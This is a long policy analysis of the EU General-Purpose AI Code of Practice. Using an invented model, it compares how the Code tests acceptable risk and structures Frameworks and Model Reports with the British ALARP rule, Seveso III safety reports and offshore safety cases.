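In this case the chairs documented their reasons well. They wrote that several indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target while defeating its purpose. For example, Heron's developer might run ten evaluations for the highest risk tier, seven of them state of the art. That is 70%, which misses the 80% target. If the developer leaves two of the three older evaluations out of the report, the share rises to seven out of eight, or 87.5%, which meets the target but gives the AI Office less evidence.

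The chairs also had concerns about particular indicators. Counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers, and the chairs thought it would not have been enough anyway. The targets for sharing evaluation tools with other companies might have created perverse incentives. Some stakeholders had read the indicators on companies' internal responsibilities as compulsory, which the chairs said they had never intended.

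Replacing the targets with explanations arguably brought the report closer to a safety case, because the AI Office can challenge what an explanation claims about a particular evaluation, while a percentage shows how many evaluations pass some test of quality. None of the indicators measured the chain of reasoning in Measure 5.3, so dropping them did not weaken the requirement for an argument.

But the targets would have set a minimum. Under the third draft, a company could meet its duty to explain the reproducibility of its evaluations by writing that nobody had reproduced any of them and giving its reasons. With a target of 50%, it would at least have had to explain why it fell so far short. The AI Office would also have received comparable figures from every company, though it could have relied on them only if companies did not choose their evaluations to suit the target.

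### What providers objected to

The providers' clearest objections were to the AI Office's role and the burden of publishing the reports, not to the quality of the argument. The second draft records their worry that sending a report to the AI Office might suggest that they needed its approval before release. In response, the chairs clarified that the report was due only when the company placed the model on the market, though they still encouraged companies to send it two weeks early. The third draft dropped that encouragement, and the final Code allows the AI Office to grant a short delay.

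Providers had a similar fear about outside testing. They argued that qualified testers were still few and that strict requirements could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders, whom the chairs did not name, strongly emphasised that outside testing before release should be mandatory. As a compromise, the chairs' second draft required outside testing in specified cases but let providers reject the testers' conclusions. A provider that disagreed had to say so in its Model Report.

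That last requirement would have helped a reviewer. If an outside tester had concluded that Heron's filters were easy to get round, the report would have contained both a possible defeater and the company's position on it. The third draft still required companies to include or link to available outside reports, subject to confidentiality, but no longer required them to state where they disagreed with those reports. The chairs did not explain the removal in their summaries of the changes.

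The drafters did explain why they dropped a follow-up check on the reports. Under the second draft, a company had to review, six months after releasing a model, whether its Model Report had followed the Framework and given enough evidence to judge compliance. The company's own staff could carry out this review, so it could not replace oversight by a regulator, but it might have caught a weak report. Many stakeholders, especially providers, said such assessments would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. The third draft removed the review and set out more clearly when companies had to update their reports.

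Successive versions of the Code required providers to publish less of the argument. In the second draft, Signatories agreed to publish their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. Providers had already complained that publishing the reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The third draft limited publication to cases where it was necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which the chairs said was closer to the Act. A provider that published a summary in place of the report still had to include a summary of its reasons for releasing the model. The final Code dropped that requirement, so a provider can give its reasons to the AI Office without publishing them.

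The drafts contain little about what civil society groups thought of these choices. The chairs wrote that they had sought compromises between providers, civil society and others, but their boxes do not record any group's view on Measure 13.8 or the wording of the justification.

### Why not "safety case"?

In the boxes in the second and third drafts, the chairs do not explain why they did not use the term "safety case", or mention that they considered it. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because Markus Anderljung had co-written a paper on safety cases for frontier AI. The drafts otherwise contain only indirect evidence of the chairs' reasons.

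The chairs' choice of vocabulary is part of the explanation. In the second draft, they wrote that their primary goal for the sections on identifying, analysing and evaluating risk was to align them with existing risk management standards. The third draft named such standards, including ISO 31000, as ways to meet some of the commitments. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, may also have encouraged this reliance on standards. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes the Act as a type of product safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards. A document that reports the results of a standard process fits easily into such a system, so the word "report" is unsurprising, but this does not show that the chairs rejected the term "safety case".

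Another possible explanation is that providers feared pre-approval. Some regulators use a safety case to decide whether an operator may proceed, so the name "safety case" might have made providers more suspicious that the AI Office would do the same. However, a safety case does not have to involve a regulator's approval, and no draft connects this fear with the choice of name.

The chairs' approach to safeguards resembled safety cases more than their vocabulary did. In the second draft, they said they preferred an "outcome-based approach" to a fixed list of safety mitigations because such a list could become outdated or even counterproductive. Safety cases arose from a similar dissatisfaction with fixed rules. If the rules do not tell a company which safeguards to use, the regulator needs the company's reasoning to judge whether the ones it chose are good enough.

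Judging each company's reasoning separately is practical only if there are few companies. The second and third drafts assumed a small number of providers and models. In the second draft, the chairs warned that if this assumption proved wrong, the Code might need significant changes, such as a more detailed tier system focused on the models with the largest or most severe risks.

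## How does the test of acceptable risk compare with the ALARP rule in industrial safety?

A company that has signed the Code must show that its model's systemic risks are acceptable by a standard it sets itself. In British industry, an operator must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Operators argue in their safety cases that they have done this. A Model Report could therefore have the form of a safety case and still prove less than a British one, because a risk can be below a company's limit and still be cheap to reduce.

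### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The test is in Commitment 4 of the European Commission's final text. Under Measure 4.1, the company first defines measurable levels of danger, called "systemic risk tiers", for each risk it has identified. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a new one. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use a different kind of criterion, unless the risk is one of the four that every Signatory must consider.

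Next, the company describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It might decide never to release a model that reaches a certain tier, or to release it only with certain safeguards, which the Framework must outline. The company must then justify how this use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable, which includes defending any limit it sets. For example, if its limit for cyberattacks is the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help, it must explain why anything short of that is acceptable.

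The company then applies its criteria to the model, with a safety margin for three kinds of error:

- The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance because users find ways to get more out of the model.
- The assessment may be wrong, because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, because somebody gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

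The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or can foresee that it soon will not, it must add safeguards and reassess, and where necessary hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it.

The Code has no independent definition of acceptable risk. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as those that Signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which is circular. The risk tiers a company uses must be "appropriate", and the company must justify how it uses them. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, could still choose most of the details when it wrote a sample Framework for an imaginary developer. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the Code does not prescribe the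 tiers it uses or the safeguards attached to them. The Code also does not prescribe a method for judging the overall risk, although every company needs one.

### What the second draft would have required

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave companies less freedom to set their own risk limits than the final text does. It required them to define, for each risk, a tier at which they would consider the risk unacceptable, at least without adequate safeguards. Where possible, the tiers were to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The draft also required companies to follow any AI Office guidance on how much risk was unacceptable. With a common scale, the AI Office could have seen directly that one company's limit was twice as high as another's. Under the final text, it may first have to work out how the two companies' scales relate.

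The second draft let companies define tiers by harmful scenarios, expected harm or the way people used the model, while the final text requires them to use measurable capabilities. This makes it easier to check whether a model has reached a tier, but a capability score does not show how likely people are to be hurt. That also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what else they need and how well their targets can defend themselves.

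The required safety margin changed from "considerable" to "appropriate", which sounds weaker, but the final text explicitly requires the margin to allow for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting safeguards. The second draft's main clause on margins covered weak testing, later improvements and general uncertainty, and a separate clause required a margin when companies justified their safeguards.

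Measure 13.1 of the second draft came closest to ALARP. It required a company to state when it would stop because its safeguards were insufficient. Safeguards were insufficient if they did not keep the risk below the unacceptable level, or if the risk was already below that level but the company had not mitigated it appropriately. A risk could therefore be below the unacceptable level and still need more work. Measure 4.2 of the final text has no equivalent of the second condition.

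### How ALARP works

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from a mining case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides secure in every travelling road, a passage that miners used to get around the pit. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the advice charity CASCAIDr.

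Lord Justice Asquith said in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and prove "a gross disproportion between them". It is not enough to show that the burden of the precaution somewhat outweighed its benefit.

SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a trade-press article, points out that this was a personal-injury claim and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the basis of modern enforcement. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has adopted Asquith's definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* starts from the presumption that the company should take the precaution. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that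 could kill 150 people is not.

ALARP is part of a wider scheme that divides risks into three regions. HSE set out the scheme for nuclear power stations and then extended it to other major industrial risks, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats it as central to its decisions. The table is based on HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
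|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Assess the risk properly, reduce it until it is ALARP, and review it from time to time |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though any reasonably practicable measure is still compulsory |

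HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that could kill at least 50 people at a major industrial site. It considers the risk intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this figure on the risk from a group of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. All these numbers are guidelines, and HSE warns against applying them rigidly.

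The upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death for British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Dangerous work is mostly in the middle region, where the operator has already met the limit and ALARP determines how much further it must reduce the risk.

HSE wrote more detailed instructions for chemical sites but has since withdrawn them. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the rules on major accident hazards) required an operator to answer two questions about its risks: "What more can I do" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the second with numbers, the operator divided the cost of a measure by the value of the harm it would prevent. In the tolerable region, the operator always had to take the measure if the result was below 1. If the result was higher, the operator still had to take the measure unless the cost was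 grossly disproportionate. The threshold for gross disproportion rose as the risk approached the limit, and the guidance mentions 10 as a suggested maximum.

A chemical plant might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. That is half of HSE's limit, so the risk is tolerable but high. A new barrier would halve the chance, saving an average of 0.0025 lives a year. At the £1.65 million per life that the guidance used in 2008, this is worth £4,125 a year, or £82,500 over 20 years. The barrier costs £400,000, nearly five times as much. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to build it, because that ratio is not grossly disproportionate for a risk so close to the limit.

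### One model under both tests

To assess the risk of cyberattacks, the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, borrows a tier from METR's sample Framework. A model reaches this tier if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer's Framework treats the risk as unacceptable if members of the public could use a model at this tier without an identity check.

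Heron fails the test once its result is adjusted for more skilled testers and better tools. In the tests, it completes challenges of up to five hours, which is well below the limit. But outside testers have in the past got about 20% more out of the developer's models than its own staff did, and the developer expects better tools to add 50% after release. Together, these allowances raise the figure to nine hours, which is over the limit.

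The developer then adds a safeguard that METR suggests. Customers who want advanced hacking functions must verify their identity, and anyone else's requests for those functions go to a weaker model. Testers without a verified account try to get around this safeguard and complete only three-hour challenges. The developer applies the same two allowances and adds 25% in case people find better ways around the safeguard.

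| Step | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in tests | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Plus 20% for weak testing | 6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Plus 50% for later improvements | 9 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Plus 25% for a failing safeguard | Not applicable | 6.75 hours |
| Below the 8-hour limit? | No | Yes |

If the developer can also explain why it trusts the customers it has checked, it can call the risk acceptable and go ahead. The result depends heavily on the margin. Heron would have passed without any safeguard if there had been no margin. If the margin in the last step had been 50% instead of 25%, the figure would have been 8.1 hours and Heron would have failed again. The Code does not specify which percentage is right, so the AI Office would have to challenge the developer's reasons for choosing 25%.

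Now suppose the developer could also hire a team to investigate suspicious accounts, for €2 million a year. The team would save the company €500,000 by catching some payment fraud. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guide to how it assesses hazardous installations, counts such savings against the cost, so the net cost is €1.5 million. The developer thinks the team would cut the remaining risk by a fifth.

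Commitment 4 does not require the developer to hire the team, because Heron is already below the limit. Under ALARP, the developer would have to hire the team or show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If the main danger is an attack that would cost its victims €500 million and would not happen without Heron, then whether ALARP requires the hire depends on how likely such an attack is.

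| Yearly chance of the attack | Yearly value of the team's work | Net cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.1 million | 15 |
| 1% | €1 million | 1.5 |
| 10% | €10 million | 0.15 |

At 10%, the team is worth hiring on any view. At 1%, it costs somewhat more than it saves, and ALARP would probably still require it. At 0.1%, the ratio is above even the highest value that HSE's guidance mentions, so the developer could refuse. (HSE's ratios concern deaths and injuries in industry, so applying them to financial losses is only an analogy.)

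### Does the duty end once a risk is acceptable?

The final text of the Code mostly suggests that it does, because the safety mitigations in Commitment 5 are meant to ensure that the risks are acceptable. On this reading, Heron's developer doesn't need the team.

The AI Office could reply that safeguards must also be "appropriate". The European Commission's text defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art" or something more innovative. In the Code's opening principles, Signatories also recognise that appropriate measures must often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception doesn't cover Heron, because nobody can conclusively rule out that it will help an attacker. If the leading developers all had teams that investigated suspicious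 accounts, the AI Office could argue that Heron's developer needed one too, even at 6.75 hours.

This argument has some force, but the wording of the commitments counts against it. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 expressly require state-of-the-art evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates, whereas Measure 5.1 requires only "appropriate" safeguards. The second draft required state-of-the-art safeguards, although it added that these need not reduce every risk as far as possible. The AI Office would therefore find it easier to object to an outdated evaluation than to a missing safeguard.

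Companies could still have to do more over time, because they must keep their Frameworks up to date with the state of the art. A company has to review its Framework at least once a year after releasing a model. If its competitors have lowered their limits or started to require stronger safeguards at the same tier, it may have to do the same or explain why its approach is just as advanced.

The Code's test of acceptable risk differs from ALARP in that Commitment 4 includes no comparison of costs and benefits. HSE distinguishes three ways to decide how much safety is enough: setting a limit that applies to everybody, comparing costs with benefits, and requiring state-of-the-art controls. Its own scheme combines all three. The Code uses limits, which each company sets for itself, and the state of the art. HSE objects to relying on the state of the art alone because furniture makers would then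 have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

The Code could therefore require more than ALARP in some cases. In HSE's view, a precaution does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it, and an operator may not have to upgrade an old plant to modern standards if the cost is too high. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond accepted practice. If one wealthy developer built an expensive filter that worked much better than existing ones, the AI Office might expect smaller competitors to match its results.

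In other cases, the Code requires less than ALARP. If no developer had ever hired a team to investigate suspicious accounts, and no researcher had proposed one, Heron's developer would not be behind the state of the art for lacking one. Under ALARP, it would still have to look for further measures and explain why it had rejected such a team. The Code requires companies to be able to justify choosing a particular best practice or state-of-the-art measure, but does not expressly require them to explain why they rejected an affordable safeguard.

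How much this gap matters depends on what a company means by "acceptable". HSE divides risk into three regions, while the Code in effect has two, acceptable and unacceptable. If a company sets its limit where HSE would put the boundary of the "broadly acceptable" region, little risk remains, and a duty to reduce it further would add little. If the company sets its limit near the top of the "tolerable" region, the Code lets it stop reducing risk when a British operator would still have most of that work to do. A tier based on hours of hacking does not show where the company has set its limit on HSE's scale.

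### ALARP without good estimates

The calculation for Heron shows a difficulty with adopting ALARP in the Code. The developer would have to know whether the yearly chance of a serious attack was nearer to 0.1% or 10%, and capability tests cannot establish this. METR warns in its sample Framework that there is no clear way to infer real-world harm from benchmark scores. Engineers at a chemical plant can draw on records of how often valves leak and pumps fail, but there is no comparable record of attacks that a new AI model made possible.

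British regulators do not always need such numbers. HSE decides most cases by comparing the operator's precautions with "good practice", the standards it has recognised as sufficient after discussions with employers, unions and others. For a new technology without recognised good practice, it starts from first principles and often relies on professional judgement. Uncertainty about the risk also tends to count against the operator. In Edwards, the owner had to prove gross disproportion, and a developer that has no idea how large a risk is will struggle to prove that the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate to it.

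Many safeguards are also cheap enough that the uncertainty doesn't matter. Suppose Heron's developer could get the same 20% reduction from a monitoring tool that costs €20,000 a year. Even if the chance of an attack were only 0.1%, the tool would prevent €100,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be worth buying at every estimate in the table. Companies that left out cheap precautions would therefore breach a duty based on ALARP, even if the duty could not settle arguments about expensive ones.

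For expensive safeguards, the burden of proof could leave a developer unable to tell when it has done enough. There is always another filter, test or investigator that might help, and the developer may never be able to prove that the next one costs too much. HSE rejects the idea that ALARP means every possible precaution, but it can do so partly because its inspectors have years of agreed practice to rely on. For frontier AI, such practice is still developing, and the few companies that build the models are creating much of it.

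A similar problem arose with medical devices when EU officials insisted on reducing risk without regard to cost, as *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes. EU rules required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". An international standard had treated this as much the same as ALARP, but the Commission objected in 2010, and the standard's European version then excluded economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

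Fraser and Bello y Villarino were writing about a different part of the AI Act, Article 9, which covers "high-risk" AI systems such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The Commission had proposed the same phrase, "as far as possible", for these systems. The two scholars argued that the phrase was unworkable and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's position and Parliament's. They thought ALARP suited AI because it favours precaution and can require more effort when the danger is greater, which matters for unlikely but very serious harms.

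The problem with the separate documents could recur in Model Reports, because Commitment 4 does not mention cost. If Heron's developer decides against the investigation team because €2 million is too much, it can leave that reason out of its justification and write only that the risk is below the limit. A rule requiring the developer to record how it weighed the cost would let the AI Office check that reasoning.

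Article 9 also shows that the EU can combine the two kinds of duty. The Commission's proposal required companies to ensure that the remaining risk was acceptable and to reduce it as far as possible. The final Act keeps both duties for high-risk systems, but requires reduction only as far as technically feasible. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Code sets only a test of acceptability.

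### Who sets the limit?

ALARP would not remove the need for a limit, because some risks are too high even if nobody can reduce them at a reasonable cost. In Britain, a public regulator publishes the limits after consulting the people affected, and ministers have had a say in some of them. Under the Code, each company chooses its own limits.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino object to leaving such choices to people without public authority. They quote the Commission's statement from 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk for society is "an eminently political responsibility". They were mainly criticising the industry-dominated bodies that write technical standards, but the objection is stronger when the company that profits from the model sets the limit. They cite press reports from January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI.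 They concede that the old level may have been too cautious, but consider commercial rivalry a poor reason to change it.

A Signatory that did the same today would have to update its Framework, record how and why it had changed, justify the new criteria and send the document to the AI Office. These requirements make it harder to relax a limit quietly, but they don't specify what the limit should be.

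Companies could set very different limits on acceptable risk. One published proposal, which METR quotes as an example of an overall limit, would allow up to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The hypothetical developer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

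HSE's limit for industrial sites allows a rough comparison. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumes that the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit for an accident that kills at least 1,000 people would then be 1 in 100,000 per year, and the developer in the sketch sets a limit a hundred times lower. The 10% proposal is harder to compare because damage to infrastructure need not kill anybody. But if it did kill 50 people, the proposal would allow a risk 500 times higher than HSE tolerates from a chemical plant. Measure 4.1 does not rule out either figure in advance, as long as the company also defines measurable tiers and can justify how it uses them.

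## How do the framework and the model report divide the work?

A company sets limits on acceptable risk for all its models in its Framework, and applies them to one model in a Model Report. Heron's developer argues in its Framework that a model scoring below 60% on the laboratory tasks is safe enough, and in the Model Report that Heron stays below 60%. A reviewer who has only the Model Report doesn't have the argument for the 60% limit.

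Industrial operators also separate the safety case for a single site from their safety management system, which is the organisation's standing policies, roles and procedures for controlling risk. Most of a Framework resembles a safety management system, but the limits it sets and the reasons for them belong to the safety case.

### The company-wide rules

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's final text, a company uses the Framework to describe how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including planned processes. Much of this description can be high-level. For example, Heron's developer may write in the Framework that models above a certain score need filters for biology questions, and leave the design of the filters to the Model Report. Similarly, if governments have a say in the company's release decisions, the company describes the standing process in the Framework and states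 in the Model Report whether their input informed the decision about Heron.

The company must also choose and justify "trigger points", the times during a model's development and use when staff run quick extra evaluations. Heron's developer might run them each time the computing power used in training doubles, and again before a new group of users gets access. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for full ones, but their results can show that the developer must test more thoroughly or repeat the whole assessment.

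In the Framework, the company must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts can look further ahead than the plans in a Model Report, which cover only the next six months. Suppose Heron's developer expects to reach the next biological tier between March and September 2028, and has written that models in that tier need identity checks. The AI Office can ask in 2027 whether anybody has started building those checks.

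### Changing the Framework

Heron's developer approved its Framework on 22 February, six weeks before the outside evaluators began their tests. This order makes it harder to pick a limit that the model happens to pass. But the Code does not stop the developer from changing the limit before release. The deadline of two weeks before release arguably applies only to the original Framework, because the Code treats updates separately and sets no minimum interval between an update and a release.

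Suppose Heron had scored 50% in the tests instead of 35%. Adding the safety margin of 15 points would give 65%, which is over the limit. The developer could raise the limit to 70% on Monday 31 May, release Heron on 1 June and give the AI Office the new Framework by 7 June. The AI Office might well object that the developer had raised the limit to fit the score, but people would already be using the model.

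A stricter limit can also affect a model that is already on the market. If the developer lowered its limit to 45%, Heron's original figure of 50% (the score of 35% plus the margin) would exceed it, and the justification in its Model Report would no longer hold. The Code's examples of reasons to update a report don't include this, but they are not exhaustive. The Code also doesn't expressly require the developer to state in the report which version of the Framework it applied, so a reviewer may have to work this out from the dates.

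After releasing a model, the company must assess its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. For Heron, the first assessment is due by 1 June 2028. It has two parts:

- **Adequacy:** whether the processes in the Framework suit the risks, given how the company develops and uses its models now and expects to over the next 12 months.
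- **Adherence:** any instances in which the company did not follow the Framework, the reasons for them, and what it must do to keep following it. If it might fail again, it must plan how to prevent that.

For example, if staff skipped the quick evaluations at one trigger point because a release was late, the developer must record this under adherence. But Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access only to the Framework and its updates, not to the assessments. So a developer that finds it broke its own rules, but sees no need to change them, does not have to report this unprompted. The AI Office could request the records under Measure 10.1, but it would have to know to ask for them.

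### Who is responsible for the risk?

In Commitment 8, Signatories agree to define who manages systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. They must describe in the Framework how they allocate responsibilities. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities, and a Signatory is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure if it assigns them as follows.

| Responsibility | Task | Who has it |
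|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Support and check that work, and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
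| Assurance | Tell the board whether the processes are adequate | For example, a head of internal audit with an audit team |

Smaller firms can use simpler arrangements, such as a single board member in place of a committee. Larger companies may depart from the table if another allocation suits their structure, but they lose the benefit of the presumption. If the head of research at Heron's developer were also its chief risk officer, the company could still argue that it had allocated all four responsibilities and complied, because the express ban on combining these jobs is part of the presumption.

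The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) explains how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for that Measure and priorities for all three Measures under the Commitment. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect.

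These methods could lead to different answers about the head of research with two jobs. The ordinary meaning of the text leaves some room for the arrangement. The text's purpose counts against it, because someone who checks their own work adds little protection. Proportionality might excuse the arrangement at a firm with 40 employees, but hardly at one with 4,000.

The allocation matters for the Model Report because a report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Even if the report does not name its approvers, the AI Office may be able to infer them from the Framework. But the Office still might not learn of an objection from the chief risk officer, although the Code counts open challenge to risk decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

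A description of roles is also weak evidence that they work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks the text of companies' frameworks for criteria that closely resemble Commitment 8, such as an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. This can reveal that a role is missing, but not whether an existing role is effective. GovAI identifies a related problem with biological risks, where outsiders have little insight into how providers monitor new findings, pass them up to management and respond.

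### Chemical sites and offshore platforms

The EU already requires sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to justify their safety in a document called a report. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town near which a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Under Article 10, the operator of a site in the directive's upper tier must write a "safety report" demonstrating that:

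- it has put its accident prevention policy and safety management system into effect;
- it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences;
- the design, construction, operation and maintenance of its equipment are adequately safe and reliable;
- it has drawn up internal emergency plans.

The report must also give the authorities enough information to decide what others may build nearby.

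The operator of a chemical site must describe its management system in the safety report itself. Under European Union rules, the system should address topics including staff roles and training, finding hazards, controlling operations and changes, monitoring performance, and audit. A Framework covers many of the same topics. One difference is that a chemical site must prepare and test emergency plans. The Code's ten commitments require a company to assign responsibility for responding to serious incidents, but they do not mention rehearsing the response. Heron's developer could therefore comply without having practised cutting off access quickly.

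The operator of a new site sends the authority its safety report a reasonable time before construction or operation. The authority must communicate its conclusions before the operator begins, and can prohibit the site from opening where appropriate. The operator reviews the report at least every five years. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) finds that installations across Europe now operate more safely, but it does not separate the effect of the safety reports from that of the rest of the directive.

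British offshore rules go further, because the operator of an oil or gas platform may not operate it until the regulator has accepted its safety case. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator to submit the case at least six months before starting, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. The regulator is HSE acting jointly with the responsible government minister.

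In the offshore safety case, the operator must demonstrate that its management system is adequate to ensure compliance with the law, that it has proper arrangements for audits, and that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. The operator must also have assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them. An independent verifier examines the equipment on which safety depends. If the verifier has reservations about the verification scheme or the list of critical equipment, the operator must note and consider them before declaring the equipment suitable.

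The regulator stays involved after it accepts a safety case. The operator must follow the procedures in the case, and failing to do so can lead to prosecution. The operator must also review the case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. A revision that materially changes the case normally requires three months' notice and a new acceptance. The regulator can also order revisions. If it does not accept them, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

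Under the Code, a Signatory can release a model without waiting for the AI Office's acceptance, or even its conclusions. The offshore timetable would be hard to apply to Heron. To release the model on 1 June 2027, the developer would have to submit a safety case by 1 December 2026, four months before the outside tests and six weeks before it knew that Heron would pass 10^25 operations. The offshore rules partly allow for this, since an operator only has to include what it can reasonably address when it submits the case. But six months is a long time to wait to release a product that the company may replace within a year.

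### Which part corresponds to which?

In both industrial regimes, the safety report or safety case describes the management system. The Code splits this material between the framework and the model report. The table shows how the main parts correspond.

| Element of the Code | Document | Closest industrial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Processes for assessing risk, with trigger points | Framework | Safety management system: finding and assessing hazards |
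| Allocation of responsibilities | Framework | Safety management system: organisation and staff |
| Resources and risk culture | No document expressly required | Safety management system: resources, staff and safety culture |
| Yearly assessment of the Framework | Internal records | Safety management system: audit and review |
| Tracking of serious incidents | Separate incident reports | Safety management system: monitoring performance |
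| Limits on acceptable risk and the reasons for them | Framework | Safety case: the standard of safety that the operator must meet |
| Description of the model and its intended behaviour | Model Report | Safety case: description of the installation |
| Justification and the conditions under which it fails | Model Report | Safety case: main argument and operating context |
| Risk analysis, test results and safeguards | Model Report | Safety case: evidence |
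| Reports by outside evaluators | Model Report | Safety case: independent verification, in part |
| Forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers | Framework | Neither |
| News about the field that affects other companies | Model Report | Neither |

Resources and culture are easy to overlook because the company need not expressly describe them in either document. The UK Government's offshore rules are more concrete in places. They require companies to give attention to building a strong safety culture, through means such as rewarding staff who report near misses and protecting whistleblowers. The Code lists similar signs of a healthy culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, but only as examples.

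The most important mismatch is in who sets the safety standard. An offshore operator has to show that its management system will ensure compliance with laws it did not write, including the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. If its own procedures are too weak for that, following them perfectly is not enough. Under the Code, the company itself writes the document that contains much of the standard.

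### Following a poor Framework

Suppose a model that scores 40% could already help volunteers with little laboratory training complete the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. The 60% limit would be far too high. Heron's developer could run every test properly, add its safety margin, arrive at 50% and record each step in the Model Report. The developer would have shown that it followed its Framework, but Heron would still be dangerous.

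Measure 4.1(3) partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to justify the 60% limit in its Framework. If the developer writes only that a panel of experts recommended 60%, the AI Office can object before looking at any particular model.

Measure 7.2 requires a justification for why this model's risks are acceptable. How much this adds depends on what "acceptable" means. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed once it has determined under Measure 4.1 that the risks are acceptable. Heron's developer could therefore argue that "acceptable" simply means "within our criteria", and that a report showing Heron at 50% against a limit of 60% is sufficient.

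The AI Office has a better argument. Measure 7.2 refers to Measure 4.1 only for the safety margins, and it requires the developer to justify why the risks are acceptable, not merely show that the model passed a test. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. On this reading, the developer must explain why the general limit is suitable for Heron. If Heron can operate laboratory robots and earlier models could not, a limit based on written troubleshooting questions may miss the main danger, even if it worked for those models.

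Measure 4.1 also requires the company to consider at least the information from its risk analysis when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code mentions "human uplift" studies as one method of evaluation, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. If Heron's developer ran one and found that the model helped novices a great deal, it could not ignore the result just because Heron had scored below 60% on another test. It would have to explain the conflict, add safeguards or change the limit.

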